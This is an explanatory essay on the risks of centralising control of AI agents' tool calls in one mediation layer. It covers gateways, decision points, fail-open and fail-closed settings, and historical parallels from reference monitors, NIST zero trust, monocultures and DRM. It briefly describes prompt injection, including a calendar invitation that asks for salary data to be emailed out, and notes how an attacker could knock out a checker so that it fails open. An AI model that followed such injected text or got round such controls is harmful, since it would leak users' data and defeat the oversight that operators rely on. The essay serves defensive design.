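# The risks of putting all AI actions on a system under one mediation layer

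## What a mediation layer for AI actions is and what can go wrong with it

A mediation layer is software that every action of an AI agent must pass through, and that can allow, change or refuse the action. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools on someone's behalf, for example by sending email, querying databases, editing files or issuing refunds. Companies put a mediation layer in front of those tools because nobody can fully predict what the model will do. It may make a mistake, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, an attack called prompt injection.

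Engineers have good reasons to want one layer that checks every action, since any unchecked path would let actions avoid the checks. But a single layer can fail for everyone at once. Whoever writes its rules gains power over every agent and user that relies on it, and its owner can make it hard to leave.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to email the quarterly sales report to the firm's outside accountant. The agent finds the file and proposes a *tool call*, a structured message that names a tool ("send email") and supplies its arguments, here a recipient, a subject line, some text and the attachment. The model only produces text, so other software has to carry out the call, and a natural place for a check is just before it does.

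The call often travels over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI agents use to find and call tools and data sources. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes three roles: the host is the application that needs a tool, the client sends the requests, and the server offers a particular capability, such as access to files or, in this case, a mailbox. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

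An *enforcement point* intercepts the call and holds it before it reaches the mail server. The enforcement point can sit inside the agent product. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI among the products and frameworks with a production hook that makes each tool call wait for a decision. It can also sit on the network, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a gateway or proxy in front of the tool server. An *AI gateway* is a server through which an organisation sends its calls to AI models or tools, and it often stores the keys for all of them.

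The enforcement point passes a description of the call to a *decision point*, the component that rules on it. In Oathpost, a mediation system that Shaw built, the description contains the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination and some counts of recent calls (Shaw, 2026, *One Policy, Four Interception Points*). The rules cover who is calling, which tools that role may use, what values the arguments may take, where the call may go, how often, and on whose behalf. For the sales report, the decision point would check whether this agent may act for this employee, whether it may send mail, whether the accountant's address is on the permitted list, and perhaps whether the agent has sent forty messages in the past hour.

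A gateway can check only the parts of a request that it reads. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have had to include the tool's name in the header, so a gateway can route or refuse a call without reading the body. The recipient's address is in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can allow or block "send email" but cannot tell whether the email is going to the accountant or a competitor.

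The layer may release the call, refuse it or hold it for a person's approval. It may also require changes, such as removing an access key from a message before it is sent. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives the full sequence as a short algorithm: evaluate the call, log the decision, ask for approval if the rules require it, alter the arguments, run the tool, redact the output and log the outcome.

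The algorithm logs a decision and its outcome separately because the two can differ. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, deliberately broke parts of Oathpost in 70 test runs and compared every request with the log. In those runs, 4,548 rulings (3.6%) reached the agent's side after it had stopped waiting. Each was logged, but under the strict setting the call never ran. An auditor who finds "allowed" beside the accountant's address therefore cannot conclude from that entry alone that the accountant received the report.

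A refused action follows the same path. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, where one calendar invitation contains a line requesting that salary information be sent to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send the email. The layer refuses both calls because the user had given the agent permission only to read a calendar, and because both calls were prompted by untrusted text. The layer does not need to recognise the invitation as an attack, however it is worded, and this is the main attraction of checking actions.

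### Checkers, rules, keys and logs

A mediation layer has at least four parts: the code that checks actions, the rules, the keys and the log. Different parties can hold these parts, but people who talk about "one layer" tend to treat them as a single thing.

The checking code consists of the enforcement and decision points. People write, approve and distribute the rules in another part of the layer, called the policy plane. In Amazon's gateway product, security and compliance teams can define the rules without changing the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). So the people who decide what an agent may do need not be the people who build it.

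Keys are the credentials that open the mailbox. If only the gateway holds them, the agent cannot bypass the gateway, but whoever operates the gateway could send mail as the employee. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US standards institute on checking every request inside an organisation's own network, separates deciding on access from issuing credentials in its model. A policy engine decides, and a policy administrator issues the session credential and opens or closes the connection. The guide adds that some products merge the two.

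The log may be the only account of what the agents did, and it can look intact when records are missing. Oathpost links its records with cryptographic hashes so that altering one breaks the chain. As a control, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before it was safely stored, then crashed it in five runs. The log lost seven decisions, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification because losing the newest records leaves the links between the earlier ones intact.

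One checker can enforce rules set by several people. The standards body OASIS built this into XACML, a language for access rules that predates today's AI agents. In OASIS's example, a person sets some conditions on the disclosure of their personal data, and the company that stores the data sets others. The checker combines these conditions by a stated method. Under "deny-overrides", any refusal blocks disclosure, while under "permit-overrides", any permission allows it. The choice of method is itself an important rule, because "permit-overrides" could let the company cancel the person's refusal. *Agentao* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in software for running agents inside other programs. Built-in safety checks, restrictions for the task at hand, rules from the user or the host program, presets and tool defaults all feed one permission check, and some refusals take effect before the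 ordinary rules are applied.

The reverse arrangement, in which several interception points consult one authority, is at least as common. Oathpost has four interception points: a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway for MCP traffic, a proxy on the network and a hook in coding agents. All four consult one decision point, which applies one operator's policy. Shaw replayed test cases through them and compared the other three with the wrapper, making 1,865 comparisons in each extended run. The rulings and records matched wherever an interception point could carry the case, except where a defect kept one of the four from consulting the decision point at all. The number of interception points is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated control is.

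### The case for a single layer

The oldest argument for a single layer is complete mediation, the design rule that a system must check every access to every object. If the mail tool has a check and the file-sharing tool does not, a hijacked agent can leak a report through file sharing. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* applies this rule to agents. Prompt injection can defeat instructions to the model. Checks inside each agent and tool are more reliable, but security logic scattered across many services is hard to audit. Amazon therefore puts a single checkpoint outside the agents and tools, which blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it.

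Amazon sells that checkpoint, which is a reason to read the argument with some care. But the complaint about scattered checks is much older than the product. OASIS observed that when staff configure each enforcement point on an ordinary company network separately, changing the security policy is expensive and unreliable, and a consolidated view of the safeguards is nearly impossible to get.

Central control also makes access easier to withdraw. If the sales agent starts behaving oddly, an operator of Oathpost can set a kill switch, a flag that stops an agent or a tool at once, instead of hunting for every password the agent holds. A recent Model Context Protocol extension lets an organisation manage access to its MCP servers through its identity provider, the system that already handles staff logins, so users log in once instead of answering repeated consent prompts. When a client later asks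 who sent the report and on whose authority, the operator can find the answer in one complete record, whereas five partial records may not contain it.

These benefits hold only for traffic that goes through the layer. An agent that can run commands on the office computer could send the report with a command-line mail program, and a gateway for MCP calls would never receive the request. Preventing this takes other measures, such as keeping the mail password from the agent or blocking its direct network access.

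A single checkpoint also faces a technical objection. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a check and find a recurring trade-off: a check close to the model has rich information about the task but weak power to stop a call, while a check close to the resource has more power to stop the call but less information. In their calendar example, a gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside address but no information about where the request came from, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let the salary email through. A guard in the software that runs the agent's plan has that information, but it can't stop a call that bypasses this software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers.

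That is a good argument against a single checkpoint, but it doesn't weaken the position of whoever writes the rules. It may even strengthen that position, because several checkpoints need coordination. Surapani and colleagues themselves describe the missing piece as a control plane that would connect the separate mechanisms. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) goes further and proposes that one component decide each case with full context, while network, identity, device and data controls carry out the decision. Engineers who take this argument seriously may end up with many enforcement points and a single policy plane.

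### Outage, capture and lock-in

NIST identified early forms of all three risks in 2020, as problems for any organisation that sends its access decisions through central components.

**Outage** means that the layer stops giving usable answers. At ten to five the database behind the decision point goes down, so the sales report due at five is not sent, and every other action the company's agents are attempting stops too. The decision point is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. NIST warned that an operational error at a hosting provider could halt an entire enterprise in this way, and that running copies in several locations reduces the danger but does not remove it.

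This can happen even when nothing is broken. On the laptop Shaw used for testing, one customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 rulings a second, with 99 in 100 arriving within half a second. A server process already holding 64 requests rejected the next one, and the caller could not distinguish this from a dead server. Better hardware would raise the rate, but the design would still be a bottleneck because each customer's log entries have to queue behind one another, and a large fleet of busy agents produces many entries.

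What happens next depends on a setting. A layer that *fails closed* refuses every action while the check is unavailable: the report waits, and so does any salary email that an attacker has requested. A layer that *fails open* lets every action through: the accountant gets the report on time, and the attacker may get the salaries. (Blocking whatever no rule permits, as Amazon's gateway does, is a different matter. It concerns a missing rule, whereas the fail setting concerns a missing answer.)

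Failing open gives an attacker a reason to knock out the checker, and it turns small faults into ways around the rules. The defect in one of Oathpost's interception points had this effect in lenient sessions, where the system only counted the affected calls as gaps in the evidence. In strict sessions, it refused them. Failing closed turns the same faults into stoppages. Oathpost lets an operator choose by role, so an agent that reads calendars might carry on while one that moves money waits. Its documentation recommends failing closed wherever the rules are meant to bind, but the product fails open by default.

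**Capture** occurs when a party that controls the rules uses them for its own ends and against those the layer is meant to serve. Suppose the firm that supplies the layer also sells an email service, and it adds a rule that blocks calls to rival mail tools, citing security. Employees get the same short refusal that a real threat would produce. Fault tests like Shaw's would not detect the problem, because every component is working as designed.

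NIST considered the insider threat, in which an administrator who can edit the rules makes an unapproved change. It recommends logging and auditing every change to the configuration. That should work reasonably well against a rogue employee, but much less well when the party that changed the rule also keeps the log or can approve its own changes.

**Lock-in** occurs when the cost of switching suppliers keeps a customer with its current one. Suppose the supplier of a company's mediation layer doubles its price. The company considers moving, but its mail credentials are in the supplier's vault, two years of records are in the supplier's log, and several hundred rules about who may email what to whom are in the supplier's format, so it pays the higher price. NIST described the same mechanism, including the long job of translating rules from one proprietary format into another.

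Open standards help with part of this. Cedar, the language for rules in Amazon's gateway, is open source, and MCP isn't tied to any one gateway. But the sample rules that AWS published use names for users and actions that are specific to Amazon's product, so a company would have to partly rewrite them before using them elsewhere. Language models can already draft Cedar rules from plain English, so rewriting the rules is probably easier than moving the keys and the history, which an open rule language doesn't help with.

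### How far older evidence carries over

Mediation layers for AI agents are too new to have much of a record on these risks. Much of the evidence comes from older systems that people had to go through to do what they wanted with their machines, including copy protection, app stores and cloud services. Each case must be checked for how closely it resembles agent mediation before it can support a claim about agents.

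Precedents for outages probably transfer best, since a decision point runs on the same kinds of database and network as any other online service. Power over rules is harder to compare. A company that writes the rules for its own gateway has control that a phone owner lacks, because the manufacturer writes the phone's rules, though the company's employees may be in the phone owner's position. The scope of the power differs too. Tallam argues that older rule engines fit agents badly because they evaluate one request at a time, from one identifiable user, and return only yes or no. An agent may read a confidential file and then send an outside email, and if each action is permitted on its own, only someone who can follow the whole session can object to the combination. Tallam's design therefore tracks the session and the chain of people and agents behind each request, and it can pause an action,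 narrow an agent's permissions or undo a step already taken. An app store approves a program before people install it, whereas a layer built to Tallam's design would rule on the program's actions as it runs, so a precedent from app stores may understate what the layer's owner could do.

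## 1972 to 2020: Security engineers ask for complete checking and warn against shared parts

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but it had no machine that it trusted to enforce those clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a specialist panel's proposal for building one. Until then, the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear every user for its most secret contents. The panel assumed instead that the attacker was already a legitimate user who could write and run programs. An AI agent that has taken instructions from a malicious web page is in a similar position, because it already has a valid login.

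The panel proposed the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it is too large for that, nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements. Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.

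Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended. The supervisor was also far too large to verify as the checker itself, since with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it several times.

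Some agent layers would probably fail the same test. A gateway that an agent can bypass from the command line fails the first requirement. A checker that uses a language model to flag suspicious emails probably fails the third, since nobody can test the model on every email it might receive.

Anderson's plan put the security functions in one or a few modules, which cleared staff would write in a secure environment so that no supplier could plant a backdoor. The panel did not have to ask who should write the rules, because they came from military classification. The panel also assumed that the hardware would either work or tolerate its own faults, and judged from experience that hardware failures seldom harmed security. The problem the reference monitor was meant to solve therefore largely excluded capture and outage.

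### Complete mediation and least common mechanism

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers. The third, complete mediation, restates Anderson's first requirement. The seventh, *least common mechanism*, is that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons to limit shared machinery. It can leak information from one user to another, and its designers have to convince every user that it is safe, which is presumably harder than convincing a few. So if a new function could go in either the supervisor, which everyone shares, or a library, which each user can treat as their own, the designer should choose the library. Users who distrust the library function can replace it or do without it, so its mistakes can't hurt them.

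The two principles are largely compatible. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, but the same component doesn't have to make all the checks, so twenty services with twenty separate checkers could satisfy both principles. The principles conflict over whether users may replace a checker. A check that stops an employee's agent from reading other people's salaries is worthless if the employee can replace it with a more lenient one. But the employee could safely replace or remove a check that stops the agent from sending the employee's own drafts too early, because it protects no one else. The compulsory shared part therefore needs to contain only the rules that protect people from one another, a limit that Anderson's demand for a small checker also supports.

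Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards designs that remember the result of an earlier check, but they did not apply complete mediation strictly. To make permission lists fast enough, they proposed copying a user's permissions into a hidden register at first use and consulting only the copy after that. A change to the list then doesn't affect programs already running until someone clears the registers. An agent layer that remembers recent rulings could keep working through a short outage of the decision point, but it might likewise allow an action minutes after the permission for it was withdrawn.

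Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that complete mediation had not held up well in practice. Security decisions on networks were split among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, and no single device had enough information to make them all. Least common mechanism was still followed, but mostly by accident, because computers had become so cheap that people no longer had to share them. A central layer for agents reverses both trends by bringing back the single checkpoint and making many users depend on the same machinery.

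### Two keys, and administrators without checks

Another principle on the 1975 list, *separation of privilege*, requires a lock to have two keys, held by different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Smith gives the example of Titan II nuclear missiles, whose launch codes were kept in a safe with two padlocks, so opening it took both members of the crew. Separation of privilege complements least common mechanism, which reduces how much people share, by dividing control over whatever remains shared.

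The drawback of requiring two keys is that both have to be available. If two approvers are each available 99.9% of the time, independently, both are available only 99.8% of the time, and approvals stop for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. That is a reason to require two keys for changes to the rules, which are fairly rare and can usually wait, but not for every email.

Later in the tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder considered who may change a file's permission list. If only the file's creator can, colleagues in the finance department may be unable to open a budget file while its creator is out sick. A hierarchy solves this by giving the system administrator power over department administrators, who have power over their staff's files. Anyone who can change permissions at one level can grant themselves access to everything below it. Saltzer and Schroeder objected that this hierarchy inevitably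 concentrates authority at the top, and that the basic scheme includes no check on the use or abuse of that authority.

They thought ordinary institutions did better. A bank manager could pay a customer who had lost a passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper, and a police officer needed a warrant to search a house. Their remedy, the *prescript*, attached a condition of this kind to each permission list. An attempt to change the list might be logged, delayed for a day, or held until a second person asked for the same change. It might also be held until a designated person gave a signal, a condition modeled on a court order. They noted that existing and proposed systems had not developed the idea very far.

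These conditions differ in strength. A log entry records the change but leaves it in force. A second signature helps against a rogue employee, but a supplier that wants its gateway to block rival mail tools can easily find two employees to sign. Only the court-order version offers much protection against that supplier, and only if the person who gives the signal does not work for the supplier.

### NIST's warnings about a central policy engine

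By 2020 a central checker was official but voluntary advice in the United States. In NIST's zero-trust guide, every connection between an organisation's resources depends on the policy engine and the policy administrator. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* later described example designs that the institute worked on with 24 collaborators. The 2020 guide also has a chapter on what can go wrong.

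NIST first warns of subverted decisions. An administrator's mistake in the rules can disrupt the whole organisation, and an attacker who controls the policy administrator can open resources that should stay closed. NIST relies on careful configuration, monitoring and a log of rule changes. The log is the weakest of the conditions that Saltzer and Schroeder had proposed 45 years earlier, because it doesn't stop a change from taking effect. NIST adds that the stored rules are themselves worth stealing, since they show an attacker which accounts lead to the valuable data.

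The guide advises organisations to prepare for outages by running copies in several locations and providing enough capacity for the expected load. An outage may affect only part of an organisation. For example, an attacker who intercepts traffic could cut off a single branch office or even one remote employee. An approved request can also fail if the policy administrator cannot reach the resource to set up the connection.

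NIST treats lock-in as a security problem as well as a commercial one, because a customer that can't leave a breached supplier without extreme cost stays exposed. In its guide, NIST advises organisations to weigh switching costs and supply-chain risks when they evaluate a supplier. This sensible advice does little for a customer who has already signed a contract.

The last warning concerns software agents that act as administrators. NIST called authenticating these agents an open issue. An agent might need only an access key where a human administrator has to pass several tests, and an attacker who could interact with the agent might trick it into granting access. NIST suggested regular retuning for an agent's mistakes but offered no specific remedy for trickery. The warning predates most of today's AI agents, but it describes something close to prompt injection aimed at the rules. Tricking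 an agent into changing a rule may do more harm than tricking it into sending one email, because the change may let through every later email that the rule would have stopped.

### What sharing a check does to downtime

Suppose a company's agents use twenty services, each with its own check. Each check works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, so it is down for 8.76 hours a year. The company could instead put its effort into one shared check that works 99.99% of the time.

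| Per year | Twenty separate checks | One shared check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downtime of each service | 8.76 hours | 53 minutes |
| Downtime added up over all services | 175 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Time with at least one service down | 174 hours | 53 minutes |
| Time with three or more down together | 35 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Time with all twenty down together | practically none | 53 minutes |

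The shared check does much better on most of these measures. An agent whose task needs all twenty services gains the most, because with separate checks, at least one of the checks it depends on is broken for 174 hours a year. But with a shared check, the company can no longer be nearly certain that most of its services will be working at any given moment.

The separate checks produce about 200 times as many hours of stoppage, nearly always with one service at a time. The shared check is therefore the worse choice only if an hour with everything stopped does more than 200 times as much harm as an hour with one service stopped. An office that loses email for an hour can telephone, and for most offices the factor is probably well below 200. A hospital that loses patient records, drug orders and staff messaging together may have no fallback left, and the factor there could be higher.

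If a thousand companies use the same supplier's check, each counts only its own 53 minutes of downtime, and none has a reason to count the harm from all thousand stopping at once.

### Failing open or closed

If blocking a legitimate action costs *V*, letting a harmful one through costs *L*, and a share *p* of attempted actions is harmful, then during an outage failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*V* per attempted action on average, and failing open costs *pL*. Failing open is cheaper when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*V*, or *p* < *V*/(*V* + *L*). If blocking a legitimate action costs $2 and letting a harmful one through costs $20,000, failing open is cheaper only when the harmful share is below 2/20,002, or about 1 in 10,000.

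Suppose the agents attempt 100,000 legitimate actions during the outage. Failing closed costs $200,000, the same as ten harmful actions. If one action in a million is normally harmful, failing open has an expected loss of about $2,000 and looks a hundred times cheaper.

That conclusion depends on *p* staying at its usual level while the check is down. It probably will if the outage comes from a random disk failure. But an attacker who can cause the outage also chooses what to send during it, and eleven harmful actions are enough to make failing open worse than failing closed. The attacker can also pick the actions with the largest *L*. Even a long record of a company's past traffic can't rule this out.

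An attacker who only wants to stop work can exploit a check that fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as a security violation alongside theft and tampering, and their examples included firing a bullet into the computer. The calculation also supports choosing whether to fail open or closed for each role, as Oathpost allows. For a calendar lookup whose worst outcome costs $20, the threshold rises to one in eleven, and an attacker would gain little by forcing the check to fail open.

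### Whether a second checker helps

Running copies in several places, as NIST advises, protects against a power cut or a broken disk, but not against a mistake in the code, which every copy shares. To guard against such mistakes, separate teams can write the same program from one specification, a method called *N-version programming*. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers have also used related designs with two programs, as on railways around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

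The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a small missile-defence problem, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

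Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were each right in more than 99% of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the preliminary analysis found common faults in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. People who work separately get the same parts of a problem wrong, perhaps because those parts are harder.

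Duplication still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a single program was wrong in about 702 cases per million on average, and that at least two programs in a trio were wrong in about 37, averaged over every possible trio of the 27 programs. Majority voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold.

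The programs had at most about a thousand lines each, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that the most critical systems need.

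For decades, the cost of writing every program several times limited N-version programming mainly to safety-critical work. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). A company could now have five versions of its decision point written in about a day, but if one model wrote all five, it would probably repeat some of its mistakes.

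Even perfectly independent checkers would not protect against a bad rule, because they all work from the same rules. If a rule is mistaken, or a supplier wrote it to favour its own email service, five checkers that work correctly will all enforce it.

### The monoculture argument

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the point about identical copies to whole societies. By one market count, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Geer and colleagues argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but that only a mix of different kinds of machine protects against an attack that spreads between them.

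Geer and colleagues connected this danger to lock-in. They feared that Microsoft would impose new restrictions on its customers and present them as the solution to insecurity. They wanted governments to limit any one operating system to half of the machines in a critical industry, and to make Microsoft publish its interfaces so that other firms' products could replace parts of its own. A trade association that had supported antitrust action against Microsoft published the report, but said that Geer and colleagues had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared, as eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts.

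Many of the replies were about cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchase and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground every plane. Bradner (2004) called the warnings accurate but irrelevant, because a buyer could hardly find more than three operating systems.

Schneier, who had co-written the report, replied to it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still thought monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the report's argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less skilled staff look after. Third, two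 systems are little better than one, since the resilience of potatoes comes from having hundreds of varieties. A mixed network may even be weaker, because an attacker can choose whichever part is easiest to break.

Whether that last objection holds depends on how a company connects its checkers. If an agent can send email through either of two gateways, an attacker needs to get past only the weaker one. If both must approve each email, the attacker has to get past both, but if either one fails, no email goes out.

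Automated diversity is also a cheaper way to get variety. Software makes each copy different in ways that matter to an attacker but not to the user. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defended a monoculture combined with this kind of diversity. Windows Vista did something similar by scrambling the position of code in memory, so that an attack written for one machine would often fail on another.

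Scrambling each copy of a program works against attacks that depend on its internal layout, but every copy would still apply a bad rule. Schneier's point about local differences is more useful for agent layers, since a thousand companies with the same gateway but their own rules would not all make the same mistake. They lose that protection if the supplier writes the rules and sends every company the same file.

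## From 1998: Copy protection and rules enforced against a device's owner

Since the 1990s, film studios and record companies have sent one set of rules to millions of machines their customers own. *Digital rights management* (DRM) is technology that lets a publisher control what people do with a film, song or book after they receive it. It is a mediation layer because every attempt to play or copy the work has to go through an approved player that enforces the publisher's rules.

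Suppose a customer rents a film for 48 hours. The service sends an encrypted file, and the customer's player requests the key needed to play it from a licence server. The server checks that the customer has paid, then returns a licence that holds the key in a form only this player can open. The licence also contains rules, which allow playback only until Saturday evening and only on a screen that supports copy protection. The player decrypts the film and enforces the rules.

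The weak point is the player, which holds the key and sits in the home of the person it restricts. The key has to stay hidden from that person, often with the help of trusted hardware. If someone extracts the key, the licensing body can revoke the player. In 2007 hackers extracted keys from software players for high-definition discs, and AACS LA, the body that licenses the encryption, retired those keys. Customers who had done nothing wrong then had to update their players before they could watch new releases.

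### A law that protects the lock

In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped publish DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. He said he wanted to watch films on Linux, which had no licensed player.

By then the US Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Its section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to circumvent technology that prevents unauthorised access to copyrighted works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures*. The section also bans making and selling tools for doing so. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop distributing DeCSS, even though some people would have used the program to watch discs they had bought. An appeals court upheld the order the next year.

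Congress did not list the rules that a publisher may enforce in this way, so Section 1201 put the force of law behind rules that private companies had written. DVD players, for example, have to honour region codes, which stop a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. This requirement comes from the licence that a manufacturer must accept to get the keys. Someone who breaks the encryption to avoid the codes can violate federal law, even if copyright law would allow everything they do with the film afterwards.

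The statute has exceptions, including for encryption research and for making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended renewing exemptions for vehicle repair, good-faith security research, and "jailbreaking" phones and televisions to run software of the user's choice. These exemptions cover circumvention but not the trade in tools for it. A farmer can therefore legally bypass the lock on a tractor to repair it, but a company that sells the farmer a program for doing so may still be breaking the law.

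### Printer cartridges, garage doors and a game-playing bot

Manufacturers soon tried to apply the law to products that had little to do with films or music. The printer maker Lexmark sold discounted cartridges on the condition that customers return them empty to Lexmark. A chip on each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not print otherwise. Static Control sold a chip that imitated the exchange so that other firms could refill the cartridges. Lexmark sued, arguing that the exchange controlled access to the printer's copyrighted software.

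A trial court sided with Lexmark in 2003, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court lifted that court's order in October 2004. Anyone who owned the printer could read the program from its memory, so the exchange restricted use of the printer but not access to the program.

Two months earlier, the Federal Circuit had rejected a similar claim from Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers. A rival, Skylink, sold a universal remote that worked with Chamberlain's openers without using their changing security code. The judges ruled that section 1201 covers only circumvention with a reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and that homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought.

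Neither ruling fully prevented similar claims. The problem for Lexmark was that its program was readable, which a manufacturer could fix by encrypting the program. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit refused to follow Chamberlain in a case about Glider, a bot that MDY sold to play *World of Warcraft* for customers while they were away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used a program called Warden to detect and block bots. The court found that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It held that MDY had still violated section 1201 by selling a tool that evaded Warden, because Warden controlled access to the live game world.

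Glider's case is the closest of these to a dispute about AI agents. A paying customer handed a task to software, the platform's checker excluded that software, and the software's maker was liable for getting around the checker. But the ruling depended on the copyrighted game world behind the check, and a mailbox or a sales database may contain nothing equivalent.

### Sony BMG's hidden software, 2005

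On 31 October 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich reported that a Sony BMG music CD had installed a *rootkit*, software that hides an intruder's presence, on his computer. The rootkit was part of XCP, one of two copy-protection systems that Sony BMG had bought from outside suppliers. Halderman and Felten analyzed both systems in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*. XCP was on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax was on 37 Sony titles and over 20 million discs. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* gives a lower total of 12.6 million, but covers only discs made between January and November 2005.

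When someone put an XCP disc into a Windows computer, an installer started automatically. While the licence agreement was on screen, the installer checked whether any of nearly 200 copying tools were running, and it ejected the disc if the user did not close them. Once installed, XCP blocked every program except its own player from reading the music. The rootkit was meant to stop people from finding and removing the software.

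One of Sony BMG's two copy-protection systems hid any file or program whose name began with a particular string of characters, whoever had put it there. Attackers could therefore hide their own programs by starting the names with that string, and at least two Trojan horses were hidden this way. Sony BMG released removal tools for both systems, but these were in some ways worse than the software they removed, because each left behind a component that any malicious web page could use to run its own code on the machine.

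MediaMax installed itself before it showed the licence agreement and stayed on the machine even if the user declined. Halderman and Felten traced such choices to the suppliers' incentives. The suppliers were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and each new installation made their product more attractive to other record labels. Sony BMG had far more to lose but probably did not know exactly what it had bought. A company that buys its agent gateway from a young supplier may also have more to lose than the supplier and not know exactly what it has bought.

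The rules did not closely follow copyright law. The players let a customer burn three copies for friends, which a copyright owner could have prohibited, but stopped the customer from moving songs to an iPod, which was legal. Other parts of Sony sold portable devices that competed with the iPod, so Sony BMG had a reason to weaken Apple. This does not prove motive, but it shows that when one party writes the rules, it can be hard to tell whether they protect copyright or serve that party's other interests.

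In January 2007 Sony BMG settled with the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, without admitting that it had broken the law. The agency's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said, "Consumers' computers belong to them." The company agreed to get consent before installing such software, provide a way to remove it, and pay customers up to $150 for damage to their computers that occurred when they tried to remove it themselves.

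### Amazon deletes Orwell, 2009

In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from some owners' Kindle e-readers and refunded them. It had learned that the publisher selling these copies through its store did not have the US rights. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student in Michigan, was left with notes that referred to pages he no longer had.

Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised within a week and called the decision stupid. The company later offered customers either the book with their notes restored or $30. It also settled a lawsuit by Gawronski for $150,000, which went to his lawyers, who promised to give part of it to charity. Amazon agreed not to delete books from American customers' Kindles without their consent, except in cases such as a refund, a court order or malicious code.

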